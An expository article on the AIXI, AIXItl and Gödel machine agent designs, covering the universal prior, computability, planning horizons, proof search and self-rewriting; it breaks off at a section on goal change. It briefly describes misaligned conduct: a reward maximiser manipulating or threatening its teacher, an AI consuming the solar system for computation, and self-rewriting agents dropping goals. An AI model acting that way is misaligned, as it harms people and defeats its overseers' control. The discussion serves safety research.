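# Making AIXI and the Gödel machine friendly

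## The agent loop, the universal prior and the meaning of "friendly"

AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine are mathematical designs for artificial agents that could, in principle, take on any task. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI and AIXItl in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Each design comes with an argument that the agent is optimal, in a stated sense, at pursuing whatever goal its builders give it, but the mathematics doesn't specify what that goal should be. Since 2003, AI safety researchers have asked whether any goal that people could write down would be safe to give such an agent. Following the argument requires a few ideas from decision theory, computer science and logic.

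### Actions, percepts and rewards

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment, which is whatever receives the action, returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Specifying an agent in this setting means specifying its policy.

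Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two computer programs. The agent writes actions on one shared tape, the environment writes percepts on another, and each has a private work tape. The two programs would be interchangeable without the reward, which Hutter includes because humans will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The agent therefore gets its goal through the reward.

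The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over some number of cycles, its horizon. It is usually uncertain which environment it faces, so it maximises expected total reward. A policy's expected total reward is the average of the totals it would collect in each possible environment, weighted by the probability of that environment. A policy that would earn 10 in one environment and 2 in another, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, has an expected total of 8.

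The length of the horizon affects how well the agent does. In an example from Hutter's 2000 paper, the environment is a series of chess games, each cycle is one move, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play terribly, even if the reward were based on a count of the pieces on the board after every move. To play well, the agent needs a horizon much longer than a typical game.

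Hutter calls the total reward the agent's utility. Other writers use "utility function" more broadly, for any rule that scores whole histories or states of the world. Such a rule can be part of the agent's own program, and its scores need not arrive through a sensor.

If an agent knew exactly how its environment worked, and had finitely many actions and percepts and a finite horizon, it could find the best policy by trying every possible behaviour. Hutter himself says this is unremarkable. But an agent in a new environment needs probabilities for hypotheses it has never tested.

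### Weighing hypotheses by their length

Ray Solomonoff proposed a source for those probabilities in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). His proposal uses a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as input, much as one laptop can run any program. Solomonoff gave each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the lengths of the inputs that make the universal machine print it.

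The construction goes as follows. Feed the universal machine a string of random bits, one coin toss per bit. A particular program of length $l$ comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, because $l$ tosses all have to fall the right way. For a program of 10 bits that is one chance in 1,024, and for 20 bits about one in a million. This is the program's weight. The universal prior of a string $x$ is then the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with $x$:

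$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $x*$ means "$x$ followed by anything". The only learning rule needed is to drop from the sum every program whose output contradicts the data so far. The remaining programs keep their original weights. To predict the next bit, one compares the total weight of the programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

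Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three programs exist. The lengths are invented.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 000000… | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Alternator | 010101… | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| Switcher | 0101, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 |

Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, but a single contradicting bit eliminates any of them. In units of 1/256, Zeros has weight 32, Alternator 8 and Switcher 1. All three print 0 first, so a first bit of 0 doesn't change their relative weights. Only Zeros predicts a second 0, so the probability of that is 32/41, or 78%. The second bit is 1, which eliminates Zeros. Alternator and Switcher agree on the third and fourth bits but disagree on what follows 0101. Their weights are 8 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If it is 1, only Switcher remains.

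The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, and some of them print for a while and then never print again. If we add to the example a fourth program, also 8 bits long, that prints 0101 and nothing more, the total weight becomes 10 units. Of these, 8 go to a next bit of 0, one to a 1, and one to neither. The probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9. For this reason the universal prior is only a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain the missing part as the probability that the string ends. The two numbers can be rescaled to sum to one while keeping their ratio, which restores 8/9 and 1/9 in the example.

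These predictions can be trusted because their total error is limited if some program can compute the sequence. Suppose that the true sequence is the output of a program 100 bits long. The data never rule that program out, so their prior probability never falls below $2^{-100}$. Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the data at least halves. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. Hutter's 2003 overview gives a related bound for computable sequences. If you take the difference between 1 and the probability given to each actual next bit, the squares of these differences have a finite sum, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar theorem in 1978 for sequences generated partly by chance. The predicted probabilities converge to the true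 ones, assuming only that some program can compute the true ones.

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine shifts them by at most a constant, because a translator from one machine to another has a fixed length. Hutter treats this dependence as slight, which is right in the long run, but a constant of 100 bits can change a starting weight by a factor of $2^{100}$.

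Hutter adapted the prior to an agent that acts by keeping the weights but making each hypothesis a program that reads actions and outputs percepts. AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under the resulting prior.

### Computable, and computable only in the limit

A function is computable if some program, for every input, eventually stops with the right answer. If the answer is a real number, the program must be able to give it to any desired precision. The universal prior is not computable, and Leike and Hutter give a short proof. Suppose a program could compute the prior. A second program could then use it at every step, printing 0 whenever the predicted chance of a 1 is above one half and printing 1 otherwise. The prior would give every bit of this infinite sequence a chance of one half or less. But when a program generates a sequence, the prior can give chances that low to at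 most as many bits of the sequence as the program has, which contradicts the assumption that the prior is computable.

A machine can approximate the prior from below. It runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds $2^{-l}$ to a running total whenever one finishes printing $x$. The total never decreases, and it converges to the true value. No one can tell how close it is at any point, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print $x$ tomorrow.

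Predictions are ratios of two such totals, so their estimates can fall as well as rise before they settle. A function is limit computable if some program can approximate it in this looser way. Leike and Hutter compare the program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped, and one close to correct if it has run long enough. An ordinary machine can't approximate anything harder without an oracle that can tell which programs halt, and Leike and Hutter regard an ideal model that needs such an oracle as useless in practice.

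Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, described AIXI's actions as limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that by default they are not, though a version that comes within any chosen margin ε of the best expected reward is limit computable. The margin helps when two actions have exactly equal value. The running estimates of their values may switch order forever, so an agent that must take the higher one may never settle, but an agent that tolerates a small loss can stick with either.

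### Proofs that a machine can check

AIXItl and the Gödel machine are designs for computers with finite resources, and both search for proofs. A formal proof system consists of axioms, which are strings of symbols accepted without proof, and inference rules, which produce new strings from old ones. The most familiar rule, for example, produces "B" from "A" and "A implies B". A proof is a sequence of strings in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A simple program can check whether a proof is valid.

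The axioms may describe a computer. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one in each cycle, unless it overflows or a certain bit signals a jump. With enough such axioms, it is possible to prove what a given program will do on given hardware, and even what its expected reward is.

The brute-force way to find a proof is to list all proofs in order of size, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof sought. A deeper limit comes from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a formal system that includes arithmetic either is inconsistent or leaves some true statements without a proof. A machine that changes itself only when it has a proof must therefore pass over some improvements. Schmidhuber is unworried because he thinks that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, since people adopt useful changes every day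 on evidence well short of proof.

### What "friendly" means

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky defines Friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that are at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Most researchers today would call such systems "aligned". The definition concerns behaviour and does not require designers to copy the human instinct for friendship or use any other particular mechanism.

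Yudkowsky excluded any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because he expected such solutions to fail in the long term. AIXI is a natural test for that standard because it has unlimited computing power by definition, so a solution cannot rely on it lacking the intelligence to find a harmful plan.

He was less definite about what friendly behaviour consists of. His usual summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant for human readers and did not expect a young AI to understand. He insisted that the friendly action depends on the facts. His example was an imaginary planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would send cars down whichever side is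 safer, so its designers need to give it the aim of reducing accidents and can let the evidence determine the side.

How well an agent pursues its goal is a separate question from whether the goal is good for people. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two at the start of his text, where creating a mind comes first and its benefit to the world lies "beyond". He attributes to sceptics a scenario in which an AI whose task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity along the way. This AI is very good at pursuing its goal. A less able machine with the same goal would have done far less harm, so the choice of goal matters more as ability increases.

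Hutter's theory is mainly about competence, but he also considered whether AI would be useful or friendly to humans. In his 2000 paper he wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, and that designers know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. He used the universal prior to handle the unknown environment and a reward channel to handle the unknown goal, which leaves the problem of the goal to whoever issues the rewards. In his 2012 survey he asked whether pure reward maximisers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly, and he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward among the things AIXI might do. He called many of these questions "essentially unexplored", but thought that a completely formal agent at least made it possible to answer them mathematically.

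### From 1964 to 2003

Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, and the convergence theorem followed in 1978. In a paper of April 2000, Hutter combined the universal prior with decision theory to obtain AIXI, which he wrote at the time as AIξ. The paper also introduced the bounded variant now known as AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Yudkowsky's text on friendly AI appeared in June 2001. By January 2003 Hutter was at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and had written the overview that presents the theory under the name AIXI. Schmidhuber, at the same institute, released the first version of his Gödel machine paper on 25 September 2003. The first disputes over whether an agent like AIXI could be friendly also date from that year.

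## How AIXI and AIXItl choose an action

Hutter proposed AIXI as a definition of the problem AI researchers were trying to solve, which he thought they had not properly defined. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, since a machine could search every possible game. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because it is difficult even to state the task exactly.

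In his 2000 paper, Hutter claimed to solve the problem of the unknown goal and environment "formally". He explained in a footnote that a formal solution is a rigorous definition that picks out the solution uniquely, so a formula that no machine can evaluate still qualifies. He also made the bolder claim that there are strong arguments for AIXI being "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", meaning the most intelligent agent not tailored to a particular environment. He expected this to be true, but the optimality theorems he could prove were weaker.

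### The equation

Suppose that the agent has completed $k-1$ cycles and must now choose its action for cycle $k$. It will keep acting until cycle $m$. Write $a_i$ for the action in cycle $i$, $e_i$ for the percept that follows it, and $r_i$ for the reward in that percept. AIXI's choice is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

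Here "arg max" means "the action that makes the rest of the expression largest". The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost sum, on the far right, runs over the environment programs $q$ that print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when they receive the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The first $k-1$ percepts have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction. The later percepts are hypothetical. The sum is the total weight of the programs that fit the past and would produce this particular future in response to these actions. Hutter requires each program to print its percept before it reads the next action, so that percepts can't depend on actions the agent has yet to take.

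Dividing these weights by the total weight of all programs that fit the past would turn them into probabilities. That total is the same for every action, so leaving out the division doesn't change the choice.

Each program is deterministic, but the sum also covers random environments. Each random environment is represented by many programs that share the same rules but contain different records of how the chance events turn out. Many papers instead write the sum as a weighted average of probabilistic environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, defines AIXI as the optimal policy for that average.

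AIXI then multiplies the weight of each future by its total reward, $r_k+\cdots+r_m$, and works backwards from the last cycle. The sum over $e_m$ averages over everything the environment might return in cycle $m$. The maximum over $a_m$ then gives the best final action, given everything earlier. The same two operations give the best action for cycle $m-1$, and so on back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. A traditional chess program searches in a similar way, but it assumes that the opponent will make the strongest reply. AIXI instead weights the possible replies by their probability, so it can take advantage of a weak opponent.

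Each maximum is inside the sums for the earlier cycles, so the agent can base later actions on earlier percepts. The equation needs no separate rule for learning or exploration, because the value of an action already includes how the agent could use what it learns. The equation also contains no description of the task the trainer had in mind. The reward is only a number in the percept, which is the underlying problem with using reward signals as goals.

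AIXI also treats its entire history as its situation, so it never returns to a familiar one. Many other learning algorithms try an action repeatedly in the same state and record the results. Hutter had in mind an agent with something like a video camera for input, which would hardly ever see the same picture twice. By his rough figures, an action and its percept together take up about $2^{16}$ bits, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible pairs, while the agent lives for $2^{32}$ cycles, or about four billion.

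### Two buttons

Suppose an agent can press button A or button B, three presses remain, and only two programs are consistent with its history. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the rewards are swapped. The programs' weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

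Working backwards, we can begin with the last two presses. The first press reveals which program is true, whichever button it is, because the programs disagree about both. After that the agent can press the button that pays, and collects 2 more. The only open question is the first press:

| First press | If the 10-bit program is true (0.8) | If the 12-bit program is true (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
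| A | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2.8 |
| B | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2.2 |

AIXI presses A. An agent that had to choose all three presses in advance could expect a total reward of at most 2.4, by pressing A each time. AIXI's expected total is 0.4 higher because it can switch to B if the first press gives no reward.

In this example both buttons are equally informative, so the agent presses A because it is more likely to give an immediate reward. A small change makes the agent give up immediate reward for information. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs, while B gives 1 under the 12-bit program and 0 under the 10-bit one. The agent then learns nothing from pressing A. Pressing B has an expected immediate reward of only 0.2, but one press shows whether B is the better button from then on.

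Whether AIXI experiments depends on how far ahead it looks. With three presses left, it never tries B, because pressing A throughout gives 1.8 and trying B first gives 1.56. With six presses left, both plans give 3.6. With ten left, trying B first is better, giving 6.32 rather than 6, because AIXI has more time to benefit if B turns out to be the better button.

### How far ahead to look

Hutter often describes AIXI as free of parameters, but he concedes that the horizon $m$ is a significant arbitrary choice. If the designers know how long the agent will run, they can set $m$ to that length. They usually don't know, because people tend to decide how long to run a machine by looking at how well it does.

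One alternative is to discount the future by multiplying the reward in cycle $k$ by $\gamma^k$, for some number $\gamma$ below 1. The total is then finite even if the agent runs forever. But this introduces a time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, which is 100 cycles for $\gamma = 0.99$, and someone has to justify that number. The horizon could also grow in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter notes that $k$-year-old people seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. He preferred a discount of $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $k$. This discount gives the agent an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

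Letting the horizon go to infinity without a discount can be disastrous. In Hutter's example, a worker earns $l$ days of holiday for every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If the worker lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only about 73 days of holiday. As the lifetime grows, the best time to stop working moves later. With an infinite lifetime, the agent works forever and its total reward is zero, the worst possible result. An agent that knew the rules from the start would do the same, so AIXI's way of learning is not the cause.

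Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. It might be a side issue as long as the horizon is large and simple to describe, such as $2^{2^{16}}$, or it might be a central topic for any AI system that plans. He supposed that an infinite horizon would lead to correct behaviour in environments that meet certain mathematical conditions, which the holiday example may violate.

### Programs that stop answering

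Like Solomonoff's prior for sequences, AIXI's prior is only a semimeasure. Some environment programs eventually stop printing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can tell which programs these are, so none can filter them out. One can still define a version of the prior without them, but Leike and Hutter show that this version is even harder to compute, and that for at least some choices of universal machine it is not even limit computable.

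In the equation above, a program counts only if it produces output in every cycle up to $m$. If it gives a reward of 1 and then stops producing output too early, the calculation leaves out that reward. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. To maximize reward, an agent should take the 1, but an agent that follows the infinite-horizon version of Hutter's formula takes ε because it ignores every future that ends.

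Leike and Hutter therefore use a different definition of value, which they call recursive. It multiplies each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward and adds the results, so later events can't cancel a reward. The missing probability then has the same effect as a reward of zero from that point on. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while the risk of ending the environment reduces the value of always taking action 2 from 2 to 2/3.

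*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. In an environment that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. If the environment can end, it can change the best policy, because an agent with positive rewards has a reason to stay alive and one with only negative rewards has a reason to die as soon as possible. Hutter assumed from the outset that rewards are never negative.

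The paper also proves that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero as long as it survives, whatever the true danger. An agent only collects data from cycles it survived, and each of those cycles eliminates programs that would have ended by then. So a long-lived AIXI will be very confident that its usual behaviour is safe, though its estimate can stay high for actions it hasn't taken.

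Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death. They think reading it as ignorance is equally natural. On that reading, a program that stops producing output has failed to predict what comes next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. They prove that the Choquet integral, a standard method for averaging under this kind of ignorance, also gives the recursive value when the goal is the usual discounted reward. The choice of interpretation therefore makes a difference for agents with more general utility functions, but not for ordinary reward-seeking agents.

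### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose that one could. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program to predict each of AIXI's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the predicted action, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation.

AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it would always receive a reward of 0. As it learned this, the reward it expected from following its policy would fall towards zero. But the environment is computable, so it has a fixed positive weight $w$ in the prior, and no percept ever contradicts it. The expected reward from deviating is therefore always at least $w$. Once the expected reward from following its policy falls below $w$, an agent that maximises expected reward has to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that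 the program computes AIXI's actions.

This proof works for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter went on to ask how far from computable AIXI is, using a scale that logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy. Level 1 contains what an ordinary program can compute. Level 2 contains what is limit computable. Level 3 contains what would be limit computable with the help of an oracle that can tell which programs halt, and level 4 requires a stronger oracle again. For each version of the agent, they proved that it lies no higher than the level shown here:

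| Version | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, counting only futures that never end | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, counting every reward | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Level 2 | Level 1 |

The bottom row shows that the universal prior makes AIXI incomputable. If the agent already knows a computable environment that never ends, and the discount is also computable, an ordinary program can plan to within any chosen margin of the best result. It might take an extremely long time, but it would finish.

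The limit-computable version of AIXI with an infinite horizon chooses an action within a margin ε of the best, not necessarily the best one, and it replaces Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon. Neither change is a great loss. The margin can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, and the new definition of value is arguably better than the old one, given the example of the agent that prefers ε to 1. The variant is still not a usable decision procedure, because a machine running the approximation will eventually settle on a good action, but an observer can't tell whether it has done so yet.

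Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable for some specially constructed universal machines. For an arbitrary universal machine, they prove only the weaker result that AIXI is not computable.

### AIXItl: choosing among programs that rate themselves

AIXI's equation ignores computing time. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted by RSA, a widely used cipher. Anyone with the public key could decrypt the message by finding the two prime factors of a large number. A short program can do this, but it would take far too long to be practical. The problem is easy for AIXI because the program is short and its running time doesn't matter. AIXItl is Hutter's attempt to take computing time into account.

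Hutter found it useless to take the obvious approach of keeping the equation and restricting the innermost sum to environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. The agent would still have to examine every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With ten possible actions, ten possible percepts and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are $10^{40}$ sequences. In chess, this search would guarantee only that the agent beats the very poor players who search the game tree by brute force in a reasonable time.

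Hutter therefore applied the limits to the agent's policy. There are about $2^l$ programs of length $l$, and some of them may choose actions very well by using shortcuts nobody has thought of. AIXItl runs them all and follows the best one, which Hutter compares to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. The hard part is identifying which program is best.

AIXItl can't calculate a program's true value, which is its expected reward under the universal prior, because that value is not computable. Instead, each candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the expected reward from following its policy in every cycle. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that always output a huge estimate would always be selected, so Hutter admits a candidate only if there is a formal proof that its estimate never exceeds its true value, whatever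 the history.

The proofs are possible because a machine can approximate this value from below, as it can the universal prior, even though no program can compute it. If a candidate runs the approximation for a million steps and outputs the total so far, its output can't be too high, because the total only grows towards the true value. With more steps, the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible value. This argument needs rewards that are never negative, since a negative reward could make the total fall.

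The algorithm has a set-up phase, which it goes through once:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a third limit that the designers choose. Check whether each string is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own value, and keep the programs for which there is a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the rest so that any program that has not answered after $t$ steps in a cycle stops, with an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action.

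It then repeats the following in every cycle:

4. Give the history so far to every remaining program and collect their actions and estimates. Each program can keep notes from earlier cycles, so it need not start from scratch.
5. Find the program with the highest estimate, and take its action.
6. Receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

In the first version of the two-button example, the candidates might look like this at the start. The estimates are invented, but the true values follow from the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

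| Candidate | True value | Its estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press B every time | 0.6 | 3.0 | Rejected, estimate too high |
| Press A every time | 2.4 | 2.4 | Admitted |
| Press A, then whichever button pays | 2.8 | 2.7 | Admitted and followed |
| The same presses, with a cautious estimate | 2.8 | 0 | Admitted, but not followed |

The last candidate plays as well as the one above it, but its estimate is too low to be useful. AIXItl can identify a good program only if the program also supplies a high estimate and a proof that covers that estimate.

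Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the three limits and has such a proof. He acknowledged that some programs may act well but take far too long to justify their actions. Others may never give too high an estimate but have no proof of this, or none short enough, as Gödel's theorem should lead us to expect. Since AIXItl can switch programs in every cycle, a program may also have to continue a plan that another one started. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is hard even for a better player.

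### What AIXItl costs

In each cycle AIXItl runs up to about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each, so the computing time per action is proportional to $2^l \cdot t$. If $l = 100$ bits and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ steps, there are about $10^{30}$ programs, and one action takes about $10^{36}$ operations. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

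These limits are tight. A hundred bits holds about a dozen typed characters, which is very little room for a program that can do anything intelligent, and each extra bit doubles the computation required.

The set-up phase is worse, taking time proportional to $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. And $l_P$ has to be much larger than $l$, because a proof about a program must contain the program. If the proofs were 1,000 bits long, about a line and a half of text, the set-up would take about $10^{307}$ operations. AIXItl's own program would be tiny, because apart from a fixed part it only needs to contain the three limits. Its length grows with the logarithm of their product.

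The guarantee therefore compares AIXItl, which uses about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, with programs that get only $t$. Hutter called the factor of $2^l$ "unreasonably large" and thought that removing it without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult. He had a method that avoided it in theory, but the method added an even larger one-off computation.

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, describes a family of computable agents without AIXItl's fixed bounds on the length of the environment program and the time per cycle. They are computable because Katayama describes environments in formal languages in which every computation terminates, so no environment can stop responding partway through. Computable agents can still be far from practical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that brute-force approximations of AIXI would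 need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal increase in measured intelligence.

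## How the Gödel machine rewrites itself, and whether it keeps its goal

AIXItl may follow a different candidate program in every cycle, but it cannot change the routine that checks the proofs and compares the estimates, even if that routine is wasteful. The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

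A program that can change all of its code can also change its goal. Giving it a friendly goal is of little use if it drops that goal the first time it rewrites itself.

### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber describes a computer that runs in discrete cycles and has a single life of $T$ cycles. Its initial software has two parts, which share the computer's time. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements. The designers also write down a utility function. Schmidhuber's usual example is the expected total reward from the present cycle $t$ to the end of the machine's life:

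$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\,r(t) + r(t+1) + \cdots + r(T)\;\middle|\;s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $r(t)$ is the reward in cycle $t$. Every cycle of proof search uses up part of the machine's life, so this function accounts for the time spent on computation. The designers could choose another function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

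The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which the designers also supply:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11 |
| Environment | Some computable probability distribution generates the inputs |
| Initial state | The content of the memory in cycle 1, including all the software |
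| Utility | The formula above |

There are also standard axioms for arithmetic and probability. The axioms about the environment can be as vague as the example or describe a completely predictable world. The initial-state axioms can describe the software completely even though they are part of it, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program, including that routine.

Schmidhuber's searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, whereas AIXItl checks every possible string. A very short technique may produce a long but repetitive proof. Each technique has a probability, which we can take to halve with every extra bit of length. The search goes through numbered phases, and in phase $i$ a technique with probability $P$ runs for $2^i P$ steps, if that is at least one step. A 10-bit technique therefore gets its first step in phase 10. In phase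 20 it gets 1,024 steps, and a 20-bit technique gets its first.

If some technique would find the proof in a given time, this search takes at most a constant multiple of that time. The multiple is proportional to $1/P$, which is about a thousand for a 10-bit technique and about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit one. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will prove that some faster search method is better and adopt that method.

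A proof technique can change a proof only through a few built-in instructions. These append an axiom, apply an inference rule or delete an old theorem to save memory, so an invalid step can't get in. Another instruction turns an observation into a theorem. After reading part of its memory, the machine can add a theorem stating what that part contained and when. Proofs can therefore use what the machine has learned from its inputs, although Schmidhuber has to add safeguards for memory that changes while the machine is reading it.

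### Why the first acceptable rewrite is the best one

The searcher is looking for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem" about it. The target theorem is an inequality:

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finishes the check before $t_1$, it waits until $t_1$ and then hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

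A machine that does not switch keeps searching. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns a reward of 1 per cycle. It has found rewrite A, which would earn 2 per cycle. After another 100 cycles of searching, it would find rewrite B, which would earn 5 per cycle. Installing either takes 10 cycles, during which the machine neither earns nor searches.

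| Plan | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for B | 100 × 1 + 890 × 5 | 4,550 |
| Install A, which deletes the proof searcher | 990 × 2 | 1,980 |
| Install A, which keeps the proof searcher, then B | 100 × 2 + 880 × 5 | 4,600 |

A version of A that deletes the searcher would double the machine's income, but the target theorem for it is false because the machine would lose the chance to find B. If A keeps the searcher, the target theorem is true, and the machine should install A if it finds a proof. It only has to prove which total is larger, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

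Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. For any utility function the designers can formalise, and assuming the axioms are consistent, a rewrite based on a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine can therefore take the first improvement it can prove without getting stuck at a local optimum, because the proof already compares that improvement with waiting for a better one.

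The argument holds only if the axioms are true as well as consistent. If the designers described the hardware wrongly, the axioms might still be consistent, and the machine could use them to prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful.

"Globally optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would otherwise have found from its axioms. This excludes useful rewrites that have no proof, or whose proofs are too long for the machine to find in its lifetime. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove any target theorem, so it runs its initial problem solver for its whole lifetime. The theorem still holds, since it applies only to rewrites the machine makes, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of performance.

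### AIXItl as a starting point

Schmidhuber proposes AIXItl as a possible initial problem solver, but thinks a Gödel machine might quickly find something better. AIXItl receives no reward during its enormous set-up phase. Computer scientists often ignore such constant overhead when they compare algorithms, but the utility function above includes it. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine can get the maximum reward in every cycle by pressing a lever. If the axioms describe this simply enough, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and press the lever instead.

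The Gödel machine is also more flexible than AIXItl, which maximises expected reward under one particular prior. A Gödel machine accepts any utility function and any assumptions about the environment that its designers can formalise. But it lacks AIXItl's guarantee of doing at least as well as every program that stays within certain limits and can justify its own estimate, so a Gödel machine that starts with a bad solver and weak axioms may remain bad.

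Schmidhuber lists several rewrites that might be useful. The machine could change how it divides its time between acting and searching for proofs, or add experiments to its behaviour to learn more about the environment. A machine with a life of 100 years might spend the first 10 building itself faster hardware. He also considers environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. Because "becoming dumb" brings more reward there, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software.

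### Which agents change their own goals

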